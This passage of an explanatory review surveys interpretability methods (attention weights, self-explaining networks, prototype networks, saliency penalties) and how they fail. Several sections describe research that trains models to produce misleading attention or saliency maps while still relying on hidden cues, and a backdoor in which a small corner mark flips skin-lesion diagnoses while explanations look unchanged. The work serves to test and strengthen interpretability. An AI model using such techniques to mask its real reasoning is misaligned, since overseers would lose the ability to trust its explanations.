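They concluded that ordinary attention learns something about which words matter for the label. The table supports this, but it is evidence about the task more than about the network. The adversarial network classified film reviews as well as the original did, yet its weights were a worse guide to the important words than equal weights were. A network can therefore predict well without informative weights, and someone who wants a particular heat map may be able to train a network to produce it.

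### Moving attention off chosen words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did this deliberately. They chose "impermissible" words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the task loss:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{\top}m)$$

The mask m is 1 for impermissible words and 0 for all others, so αᵀm is the total attention on the impermissible words. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 when they receive 99% of the attention, 0.07 when they receive half, and zero when they receive none. The penalty depends only on this attention, not on whether the network uses the words.

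In the main task, a network read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a useful clue. In another task, the label was simply the gender of the pronouns. In a third, the network judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was impermissible. These are the results with λ at 0.1:

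| Task and network | Attention on impermissible words, without → with penalty | Accuracy, without → with penalty | Accuracy with those words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 96.8% → under 0.000001% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 96.2% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.7% | 50.4% |

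BERT is a larger network with many sets of attention weights, and its row gives the highest attention in any of them. In three of the four rows, the network remained more accurate than it could have been without the impermissible words. The BiLSTM on the sentiment task lost much of its accuracy, possibly because it had too few parameters to satisfy both terms of the loss.

The networks used both loopholes in the "dull film" example. The BiLSTM moved information about the pronouns into neighbouring vectors. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still identified the gender in more than 99% of cases. A network without an encoder could not move information between vectors. It learned to make the pronouns' vectors much longer, which compensated for their small weights, so setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

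In a sequence-reversal task, the penalty reduced attention on the correct input word from 94.1% to 0.01%, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. The workaround varied from run to run in the sequence tasks, with some runs shifting the attention by one or two positions and others putting all of it on the first position.

To test whether people would notice the manipulation, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heat maps from the occupation task and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students thought it had for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although both networks relied on gender. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ordinary maps scored 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Maps made with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial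 method scored 1.00, because they usually highlighted a single uninformative word. Pruthi and colleagues' penalty left "medicine" and other relevant words highlighted, so its maps looked reasonable. Three students are a small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

### Making the vectors less alike

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, changed the vectors instead of the weights. They measured how alike a text's m vectors are by their "conicity", the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean vector h̄:

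$$\text{conicity}(H)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\cos(h_t,\bar h)$$

Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction, as in the example where all three were −2. In ordinary LSTMs, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. Mohankumar and colleagues added λ times the conicity to the training loss, which penalizes similarity in the vectors' directions. On film reviews, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell most on questions about news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%.

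After this training, shuffling the weights changed the predictions much more, and on several datasets removing fewer of the highly weighted vectors was enough to flip the decision. The objective partly explains this, because which vector gets a large weight matters more when the vectors differ. It does not guarantee that each vector represents the word at its own position.

Comparisons with the input words are better evidence of that. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the correlation between weights and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79, and the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. On film reviews, the share of attention on the words that a selector chose for the network rose from 47% to 76%. But when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

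Another popular idea is to make attention sparse, so that only a few words have any weight. The sparsemax function can give weights of exactly zero. For the scores 0, 2 and 1, it gives 0, 1 and 0. The heat map would then show only "dull". But if all three vectors are −2, the choice of weights still makes no difference to the output.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that sparsity makes attention more interpretable. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and the importance of the input words fell as they made attention sparser. They suspect that sparsity encourages the encoder to mix more context into each vector, but their own measurements give this little support, since they found less mixing with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons. They also mention an earlier study by Treviso and Martins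 in which sparsity did make attention more useful for explaining a model.

The penalty of Pruthi and colleagues and the sparsemax function both act on the weights, so the encoder can still adapt so that the weights matter less. The conicity term acts on the vectors and makes it harder for the network to hold the same information at every position. Researchers can test whether the weights are informative about the computation by moving or removing the large ones and checking whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, training has changed only the heat map.

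The conicity term closes only one of the two loopholes, because it compares the vectors' directions but does not limit their lengths. This matters less in an LSTM, where every number in the output vectors lies between −1 and 1.

### Training attention on human highlights

Other researchers train attention to match words that people have highlighted. (Some place a similar penalty on gradients.) Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned BERT to sort posts into normal, offensive and hateful. For offensive and hateful posts, they added a penalty for the difference between the attention a_i on each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) and the human highlight r_i, which is 1 or 0:

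$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

The weights add up to 1, so if people highlighted four tokens, the penalty is lowest when each gets a weight of 0.25. This trains the network to treat all highlighted tokens as equally important, whether or not they are.

With λ at 10, a score for overlap with the human highlights rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention to 0.539, and accuracy rose slightly, from 69.0% to 69.6%. Only one of the two faithfulness tests supports the abstract's description of the explanations as "more faithful". Removing the highlighted words should hurt the prediction, but it did so less after the training (a drop of 0.417) than with ordinary attention (0.447). Keeping only the highlighted words should preserve the prediction, and the trained attention did better on this test.

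BERT has 144 attention heads, each with its own weights. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised one of them and found that the choice of head made little difference within the upper half of the network. If almost any of these heads can learn to match human highlights while the classifier stays about as accurate, the match is weak evidence of what the classifier relies on. The training did affect some of the network's behaviour, making it worse at telling toxic posts from normal ones when the posts mention identity groups (the AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.714).

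*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) also reports that supervision can make attention more plausible without lowering accuracy, and that encoders that mix in a lot of context make it less plausible. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a separate network, ExpNet, to turn a transformer's attention patterns into highlights like those people make. The paper argues that plausibility is the better measure, partly because a network can compensate for the words that a faithfulness test removes. But ExpNet's highlights can match people's even if the classifier used something else.

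### Attention in large language models

The early dispute was mostly about recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Today's language models are transformers with dozens of attention layers and many heads in each, so there is no single set of weights to read. Whether attention weights are evidence of how a model works is still contested, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that attention-based methods for identifying which parts of a prompt influenced the output are accurate for some models but highly inaccurate for others.

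An "attention sink" is a token, often the first, that attracts a large share of the attention regardless of the text's content. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) lists harms of sinks, including that they dominate attention maps and make the maps harder to interpret.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by measuring how much each token adds to the attention layer's output o:

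$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\cos(o,v_j)$$

Here v_j is token j's vector in the layer's weighted sum. The formula multiplies the attention weight by the vector's length relative to the output's and by how closely their directions match. For example, if a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of 0.1, and another token has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of 3, the output is 0.68. The sink receives 80% of the attention but contributes only 12% of the output. A contribution is negative if the vector points against the output.

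They compared several such measures in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the vectors each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention was the least faithful measure. Accounting for the vectors' length made the measure more faithful, and accounting for their direction improved it further. The main comparison left the sinks in place, because removing them does disproportionate damage and would have counted against attention.

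The pattern that Jain and Wallace described also appears in models that process both pictures and text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when the researchers removed a sink in the picture, its attention went to a sink in the text instead of to the object in question. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same. This matters because some methods use the map to crop pictures or choose which tokens to discard.

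To trace attention back to the original words, researchers often use attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as one of two standard methods for transformers. It multiplies the weights of successive layers:

$$\tilde A=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)}+I\big)$$

A^(ℓ) contains the attention weights of layer ℓ, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token's vector that passes through the layer unchanged. Rollout accounts for mixing between layers but ignores the length and direction of the vectors, so it can still assign too much importance to a sink.

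Many researchers now intervene on attention heads instead of reading their weights, a change that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces to the 2019 dispute. Some do both. To find which tokens matter when Llama 3.1 8B reasons about numbers, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's vector and by the causal effect of the head. To measure that effect, the researchers run the model on two versions of an input, copy the head's output from one run into the other, and record how much the probability of a given answer changes. A token with a large weight scores low if its vector is short or if the head has no effect on the answer. But the score is still for a position inside the network, where the vector may contain information from other words.

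## Self-explaining networks and prototype networks

An attention layer computes a weighted sum, but the rest of the network can put anything into the vectors it adds. Two other designs are meant to make the terms of the sum readable too. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) adds up concepts learned without labels, and a prototype network adds up similarities to patches of training images. A reader can check the final sum exactly, but ordinary neural networks still compute its terms.

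### A linear model whose weights change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which people can read because each feature has a fixed weight and the contributions simply add up. They kept the sum, but one network chooses new weights for each input and another turns the raw features into concepts:

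$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here h_i(x) is the degree to which concept i is present, and θ_i(x) is its relevance to the answer. In one of their examples, a concept that seems to stand for diagonal strokes counts strongly towards the answer "7".

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that, without further constraints, this model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore penalise relevances that change when the input changes slightly:

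$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\big\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J^h_x(x)\big\|$$

The first term is how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each input feature. J describes how the concepts respond to the same change, so the second term is how the answer would respond if the relevances stayed fixed. By the product rule, the difference between the two terms is Σ h_i∇θ_i, the part of the response that comes from changes in the relevances.

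For example, if a single feature x serves as its own concept and θ(x) = x, the answer is x². At x = 2, the stated relevance is 2, but the answer rises at a rate of 4 per unit of x. The penalty is the difference, 2. If θ were 3 everywhere near this point, the answer would rise by 3 per unit and the penalty would be zero.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_y+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta+\xi\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

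where L_y is the classification error. L_h is the error that a decoder makes when it rebuilds the input from the concepts, so it rewards concepts that preserve information. Sparsity, a preference for few active concepts, is meant to stop them from overlapping. To show people what a concept stands for, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola display the training examples in which it has the highest values.

### Concepts that are always 1

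Suppose a model has one concept, whose value is 1 for every input, and θ is an arbitrary network. Then f(x) = θ(x). The explanation for a picture of a 7 might be that the concept is fully present and has a relevance of 9.2 to the answer "7". This has the required form but only repeats the network's score.

The formal definition of a SENN excludes this case. It requires that, near any input, θ changes by no more than some constant times the change in h. If h never changes, θ cannot change either.

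The training loss only discourages it. When h is constant, J is zero and the penalty becomes the size of ∇f, the sensitivity of the answer to the pixels. Training measures this sensitivity only at the training images, so the network can be insensitive around each of them and change its answer in between. The penalty may also have little weight. In one demonstration on handwritten digits, λ was 0.0002, so even a gradient of length 100 would add only 0.02 to the loss, compared with a loss of 2.3 for guessing among the ten digits.

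The penalty also misses changes in relevance that cancel out. If two concepts both have the value 1, relevances of 5 and −2 add up to 3, and so do relevances of 1 and 2. The explanation can switch between these two pairs for nearly identical pictures without raising the penalty, because the answer stays the same.

The reconstruction loss discourages constant concepts more directly, because they carry no information about the picture, so the decoder would have to draw the same digit every time. But the weight on this loss, ξ, listed in the paper's appendix as the sparsity strength, is 0.00002. If the error is the squared difference summed over 784 standardised pixels, always drawing the average digit adds at most 0.016 to the total loss. The network can avoid even this penalty by keeping one constant concept for the answer and storing the picture in the other concepts, whose relevances it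 sets to zero.

A model can satisfy even the formal definition if the arbitrary network is moved from θ to h. An ordinary classifier already ends in a weighted sum with fixed weights. If we call the last hidden layer h and the fixed weights θ, the relevances never change and the stability penalty is exactly zero. Spare concepts can again keep the reconstruction loss low. Sparsity does little to prevent this, since a single concept that holds the whole answer is very sparse. None of the terms requires a concept to be one that a person would recognise.

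The situation is much better when h(x) = x and the features are meaningful, such as age or number of prior offences, because the concepts keep their meaning throughout training and the penalty directly compares the stated relevances with the answer's sensitivity to each feature.

### Stable relevances, unstable concepts

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in the original experiments. On the digits, accuracy was 99.11% without it and 98.7% at the highest setting, λ = 1. A SENN predicting COMPAS risk scores from the raw features reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, a SENN reached 78.56%.

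To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the change that altered the relevances most. SENN was consistently more stable than the post-hoc methods they tested. In the COMPAS data, they also compared two people who differed only in whether the record listed them as African American. With the penalty, their explanations were more consistent.

But the stability score covers only the relevances θ, although the paper defines an explanation as both the relevances and the concept values. The score also divides the change in relevances by the change in concepts, so a SENN whose concept values change sharply can look more stable. The faithfulness test, which sets one relevance to zero and measures how far the predicted probability falls, is also weak. In a model that sums the products θ_i h_i, setting θ_i to zero removes exactly that product from the score, so a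 good result follows largely from the model's form.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, tested the concepts instead, by slightly altering a picture of a 9 so that its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and the relevances hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered picture's concept values were typically closer to those of a different digit than an ordinary picture's are to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

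They also tested PrototypeDL, an earlier network that compares whole images with 15 learned prototypes. Its θ is constant, so it meets the stability condition perfectly. Before the alteration, a picture of a 2 was 0.23 and 0.34 away from the two prototypes of a 2. Afterwards, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, yet the network still answered "2". The arithmetic was still correct because the final layer uses all 15 distances, but someone who looked at the nearest prototype would have been confused.

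These alterations were designed to cause trouble, and tests on ordinary pictures give a more mixed result. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared the five concepts of a SENN trained on digits with four named by people. Three of the five matched vertical lines, horizontal lines and loops reasonably well, and the other two had no good match. The "vertical line" concept correlated at 0.71 with vertical lines but also at −0.69 with curvature, so it could equally well stand for the absence of curves.

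*C-SENN* (2022) reports that the concepts become harder to interpret in complex scenes such as driving, and uses contrastive learning to improve them. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) reports that concept-based models can represent the same class with different concepts in different kinds of image. *Q-SENN* (2023) describes the original design as too inaccurate for data more complex than the digits, and replaces the changing relevances with a sparse final layer whose weights take only a few values. This makes the final step easier to read. The paper separately measures whether the learned features correspond to human concepts or merely detect classes.

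### Comparing patches with stored patches

Prototype networks give a more concrete explanation by matching part of a picture to a similar-looking part of a training picture. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet.

On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet works as follows:

1. An image network turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch.
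2. The model compares all 49 vectors with each of 2,000 stored prototypes, ten per species.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity.
4. It computes each species' score as a weighted sum of these similarities.

If z is a patch's vector and p_j a prototype, the similarity is

$$s_j=\max_{z}\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. In the paper's example, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. With those weights, the two similarities contribute 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the score for the clay-coloured sparrow, and −0.53 to the score for the Brewer's sparrow.

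Training first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together. The loss combines a classification term, a term that pulls at least one patch of each picture towards a prototype of its own species, and a term that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training picture of the same species, so that there is a real patch to show the user. Finally, training adjusts the weights of the sum.

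All these terms measure distances between vectors, not how similar the patches look. Suppose the image network gave every patch of every clay-coloured sparrow photograph, including patches of sky, the same vector, and used a different vector for each species. Classification would be perfect and the extra terms would be satisfied, but the explanation might match a patch of sky to a sparrow's head. This is the counterpart of a SENN whose concepts already contain the answer. A milder version occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes showed the background, and they added a step to remove these.

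### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that a prototype network's explanation works only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested whether the network would match patches that look different to a person, and whether it would fail to match patches that look similar.

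First they tried to move the best match for a prototype to a different part of the bird by changing pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. In one picture, the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach. They counted a picture as a success if they could move the match for any of its five strongest prototypes. They succeeded in 99.5% of the pictures with one image network and 93.0% with another.

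Their second experiment used strong JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. They compressed the pictures of half the species and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. With one image network, accuracy was 80% on test pictures compressed in the same way, but 45% on the uncompressed originals. The whole drop comes from the species whose pictures changed, so accuracy on those must have fallen by about 70 percentage points. The network had learned to use the compression marks, but the explanations showed matching bird parts and gave no sensible indication that the compression mattered.

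This is the more worrying result, because pictures from different hospitals or cameras can differ in similar ways. Hoffmann and colleagues expected such flaws to be harder to spot in medical images than in pictures of birds.

Both problems have partial remedies. Adversarial training, which adds disruptive noise to the training pictures, cut the success rates in the first experiment to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 20 percentage points. The remedy for the second problem was to compress a random half of the training pictures of every species. Accuracy was then 76% on the original pictures and 75% on the compressed ones. This remedy has little downside, but a developer has to know which artefact to vary.

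### Whether the box marks the right place

ProtoPNet shows the user a box around the part of the image that matches a prototype. It draws the box by enlarging a 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the image. But the vector used to compute each similarity can depend on pixels far outside its patch, just as a word's vector in an attention network can contain information from other words.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this by changing only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that most reduced the similarity score. If the score depended only on the box, it would not change. They also trained models with two remedies. The first hides or distorts random rectangles in the training pictures. The second, an alignment loss, runs the network again with everything outside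 the matching region hidden and penalises differences between the two similarity maps.

| ProtoPNet's training | Shift of the box | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before → after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| Random rectangles | 16.7% | 5.0% | 78.6% → 77.0% |
| Rectangles and alignment loss | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |

The shift is the fraction of the two boxes' combined area that they do not share. The random rectangles alone removed most of the drop in similarity and even improved accuracy. The alignment loss made the box even more reliable but lengthened training by about 40%. These are worst-case changes, so they show how much the score can depend on the surroundings, not how much it usually does.

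The remedies worked less well for some related designs. In ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, the shift fell only from 31.8% to 30.0%. In ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, combining the strongest alignment loss with the rectangles reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 72.4%.

A reliable box fixes only one of the problems. It shows which pixels the similarity depends on, but those pixels may still not look like the prototype to a person.

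### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the stored bird patches in ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network, with patches of cars. They chose the car patches whose vectors were closest to the original prototypes, then retrained the model. The best version still identified 85.7% of the birds, compared with 87.2% before the swap. The smallest network's accuracy fell more, from 84.5% to 77.8%. One manipulated model explained its recognition of a least auklet by the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

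Baniecki and Biecek conclude that the design has an inherent flaw. The experiment shows that good accuracy isn't evidence that the pictures are good explanations, because the classifier uses the vectors, and a very different picture can have nearly the same vector. It doesn't prove that the original bird patches were bad explanations, since the replacement vectors were chosen to be close to the original ones. Blue birds matched blue cars, and a black wing matched a black car door, which suggests that some of the vectors may stand for colour. A user who sees a patch of wing may think the network is using its shape when it is using its colour.

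Chen and colleagues reasonably distinguished ProtoPNet from post-hoc methods on the grounds that it uses the similarities it displays to compute its answer. They also proved that replacing a prototype with a training patch has a limited effect on the scores if the vector moves only a short distance. The later experiments don't contradict either point. But the theorem's conditions concern distances between vectors, so it would apply equally to a patch showing a car if that patch's vector were close enough.

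SENN and ProtoPNet therefore have the same weakness. The sum is transparent, but the user interprets the concepts or prototypes in it from a few example pictures, and the loss does not measure whether that interpretation is correct. A concept bottleneck at least has human labels for its concepts, so Baniecki and Biecek consider it immune to this kind of swap, although its concept scores can still leak extra information.

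### Repairs and recent evaluations

Some repairs give the user more information. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) examines why the model rates a patch and a prototype as similar, and *This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows several training patches for each prototype. If every example is blue but the shapes differ, the user can guess that colour matters. Neither method by itself changes how the network measures similarity.

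PIP-Net is designed to change the measure by training the network to give two altered copies of the same picture similar prototype scores, so that the scores depend less on details people would ignore. It doesn't replace its prototypes with stored patches, so the swap with cars doesn't apply to it.

Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who controls the training can still mislead users of PIP-Net. They trained models to change their diagnosis of a skin lesion when a small mark appeared in a corner, while keeping the explanation close to the original. The mark changed 82% to 91% of the diagnoses, depending on the image network. PIP-Net's answer is a weighted sum of prototype scores, so those scores must have changed even though the explanation looked much the same. Baniecki and Biecek also could not reproduce PIP-Net's reported ability to recognise unfamiliar input. Their medical models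 accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

Researchers are still working out how to evaluate these models. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) applied 22 measures, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. One of their four datasets shows animals against different backgrounds in training and testing, to check whether the prototypes track the animal rather than the background. Schlinge et al. consider such models not yet reliable enough to assist human decisions, citing evidence that users struggle to predict a model's answer from its explanation.

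ProtoScore, a benchmark from *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), evaluates prototypes only in the network's internal space. It can check whether they represent the dataset well there, but not whether things that are close in that space also look similar to a person, which was the concern Hoffmann and colleagues raised.

The accuracy claims for prototype networks have held up best. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet that reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with the 79.2% its designers reported, and Baniecki and Biecek's unmodified ProtoViT was slightly more accurate than the original. The claim that users can see what the network compares has held up only partly, and mostly for models given extra training, such as Sacha and colleagues' training with random rectangles.

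*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that helps explain why this training matters. An explanation's relevance scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the model must have been trained on inputs or internal states altered in the same way. SENN's test, which sets relevances to zero, largely meets the first condition by construction, but the original training never removed a concept, so it does not meet the second. Training with the random rectangles meets the second condition for pictures with hidden parts, so if hiding a region changes the model's answer, the change is less likely to be just a reaction to an odd-looking picture.

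## Penalties that make a model's saliency maps look right

Prototype networks need a special design, but researchers can compute a saliency map for almost any image classifier. They can also add a term to the training loss that penalises the network when its map highlights the wrong part of the picture. This sometimes teaches the network to use the right evidence, but it can also correct the map while the network keeps using the same evidence.

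### A penalty on the gradient

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the model's output would respond to a very small change in each pixel. Pixels with large gradients appear bright, and those with gradients near zero appear dark.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for large gradients on features that people have marked as irrelevant:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Big(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2,\qquad s_n=\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}$$

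Here L_task is the ordinary classification loss, x_nd is the value of feature d in example n, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model assigns to class k for that example. The mask A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The loss does not reward large gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

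The penalty uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which worked best in practice. This may be because a penalty on the gradient of the probability itself would almost vanish when the model is confident. For example, when a linear model with two classes is 99% confident, that gradient is only about 0.01 times a feature's weight, while the gradient in the formula is 0.98 times the weight.

To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each handwritten digit. In the training pictures, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 had a square of brightness 180 and every 7 had one of brightness 80. In the test pictures, the brightness was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. The saliency map showed that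 the network mistook one 7 for a 3 because of the square.

The researchers then set the mask to 1 on the squares and trained again. As long as the network relied on the square, its gradient there was large, and so was the penalty. Training could reduce the penalty by making the network rely less on the square, but its answers would then get worse unless it learned the shapes of the digits. Test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without the squares.

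Another test combined tumour measurements with four flower measurements, using one flower species for each diagnosis. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81% when the model was trained without the penalty, but barely changed it when the model was trained with the penalty.

Choosing λ₁ is hard because held-out data usually contain the same misleading cue, so a model that uses the cue does well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal.

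### Flat at the training points

This penalty has the same loophole as the stability penalty of a SENN, because both measure gradients only at the training examples. For instance, the grey squares have only ten brightness levels, 25 apart. A network's output could stay flat around each level and change only halfway between levels. Its gradient on the square would then be zero in every training picture, and so would the penalty, but the square could still determine the answer.

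Training evidently did not produce this solution for the grey squares, but Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) produced a similar one in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They trained a network to classify points on a plane without using their height. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between. It straightened only when they also strongly penalized large parameters, which makes the network's whole response smoother and can reduce accuracy.

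An alternative to penalising the gradient in the irrelevant region is to change the region itself. One version finds the noise in that region that most harms the network's answer, then trains the network to answer correctly despite it. The table compares the methods on three tasks. The first is to recognise digits in pictures where a cue fills half the image. The second is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, with test pictures that have a uniform background. The third is to tell harmless skin lesions from cancers, where half of the harmless lesions and none of the cancers have a coloured patch beside them.

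| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, average | 15.1% | 72.5% | 67.6% | 96.9% |
| Leaves, worse class | 54.8% | 68.2% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions, worst group | 55.9% | 60.2% | 64.4% | 67.5% |

The gradient penalty helped on all three tasks. On the skin lesions, it raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. That loss would matter a good deal to a patient, even though some of it is to be expected, since a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer gets many cancers right for a bad reason.

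On the digits, the network satisfied the penalty in another way, by becoming less sensitive to everything. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the cue was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. With another method, which alters the irrelevant region, the gradient on the cue was 6.7, but this was only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. The two methods have different weaknesses, which helps explain why combining them worked so well.

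### When random regions help as much

Better accuracy after this kind of training does not prove that the marked regions were responsible. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined models that answer questions about pictures. In their main dataset, the common answers deliberately differ between training and testing. For example, "tennis" might be the usual answer to questions about sport in training but not in the test. A model that guesses from the question alone will then do badly.

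Two methods, HINT and SCR, penalise a model if its gradients favour regions that people consider unimportant. Both improved test accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, apparently because the models had started to use the right parts of the picture. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions:

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
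| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The versions of HINT also tended to get the same questions right. Any two were both right or both wrong on at least 89.7% of the test questions, compared with 82% to 84% for each version paired with the ordinary model.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss acts as a regulariser. It interferes with learning the training data, so the model forgets which answers are common for each type of question. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On a dataset where the common answers stay the same at test time, forgetting them should lower accuracy, and training with the relevant regions lowered it from 64.4% to 61.3%.

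They then tried a term that uses no regions and trains the model to give every possible answer, including the correct one, a score of zero. It raised test accuracy to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data.

Using the relevant regions improved the saliency maps somewhat, but in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

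*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reports the reverse case, in which a network uses the right evidence but its map looks wrong. The task was to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. A box's position revealed the answer in training and was reversed in the test. A network that was trained on pictures with everything except the crosses scrambled did well on complete test pictures, but its saliency map still highlighted the box. On medical images, several methods that used experts' masks improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but accuracy was not reliably higher when the map matched the mask more closely.

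### Changing the map on purpose

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained image networks to produce misleading saliency maps. Some networks' maps highlighted the border of every picture, wherever the object was. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, and the maps were also misleading for pictures outside the training set.

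To check whether the networks had really switched to other evidence, the researchers took a network they had trained to stop highlighting its most important pixels, and removed pixels from its input in order of importance. When they used the order given by the original map, the retrained network's score fell almost exactly as the original network's had. The score fell more slowly with the order given by the new map than with a random order, so the network was still using much the same pixels as before.

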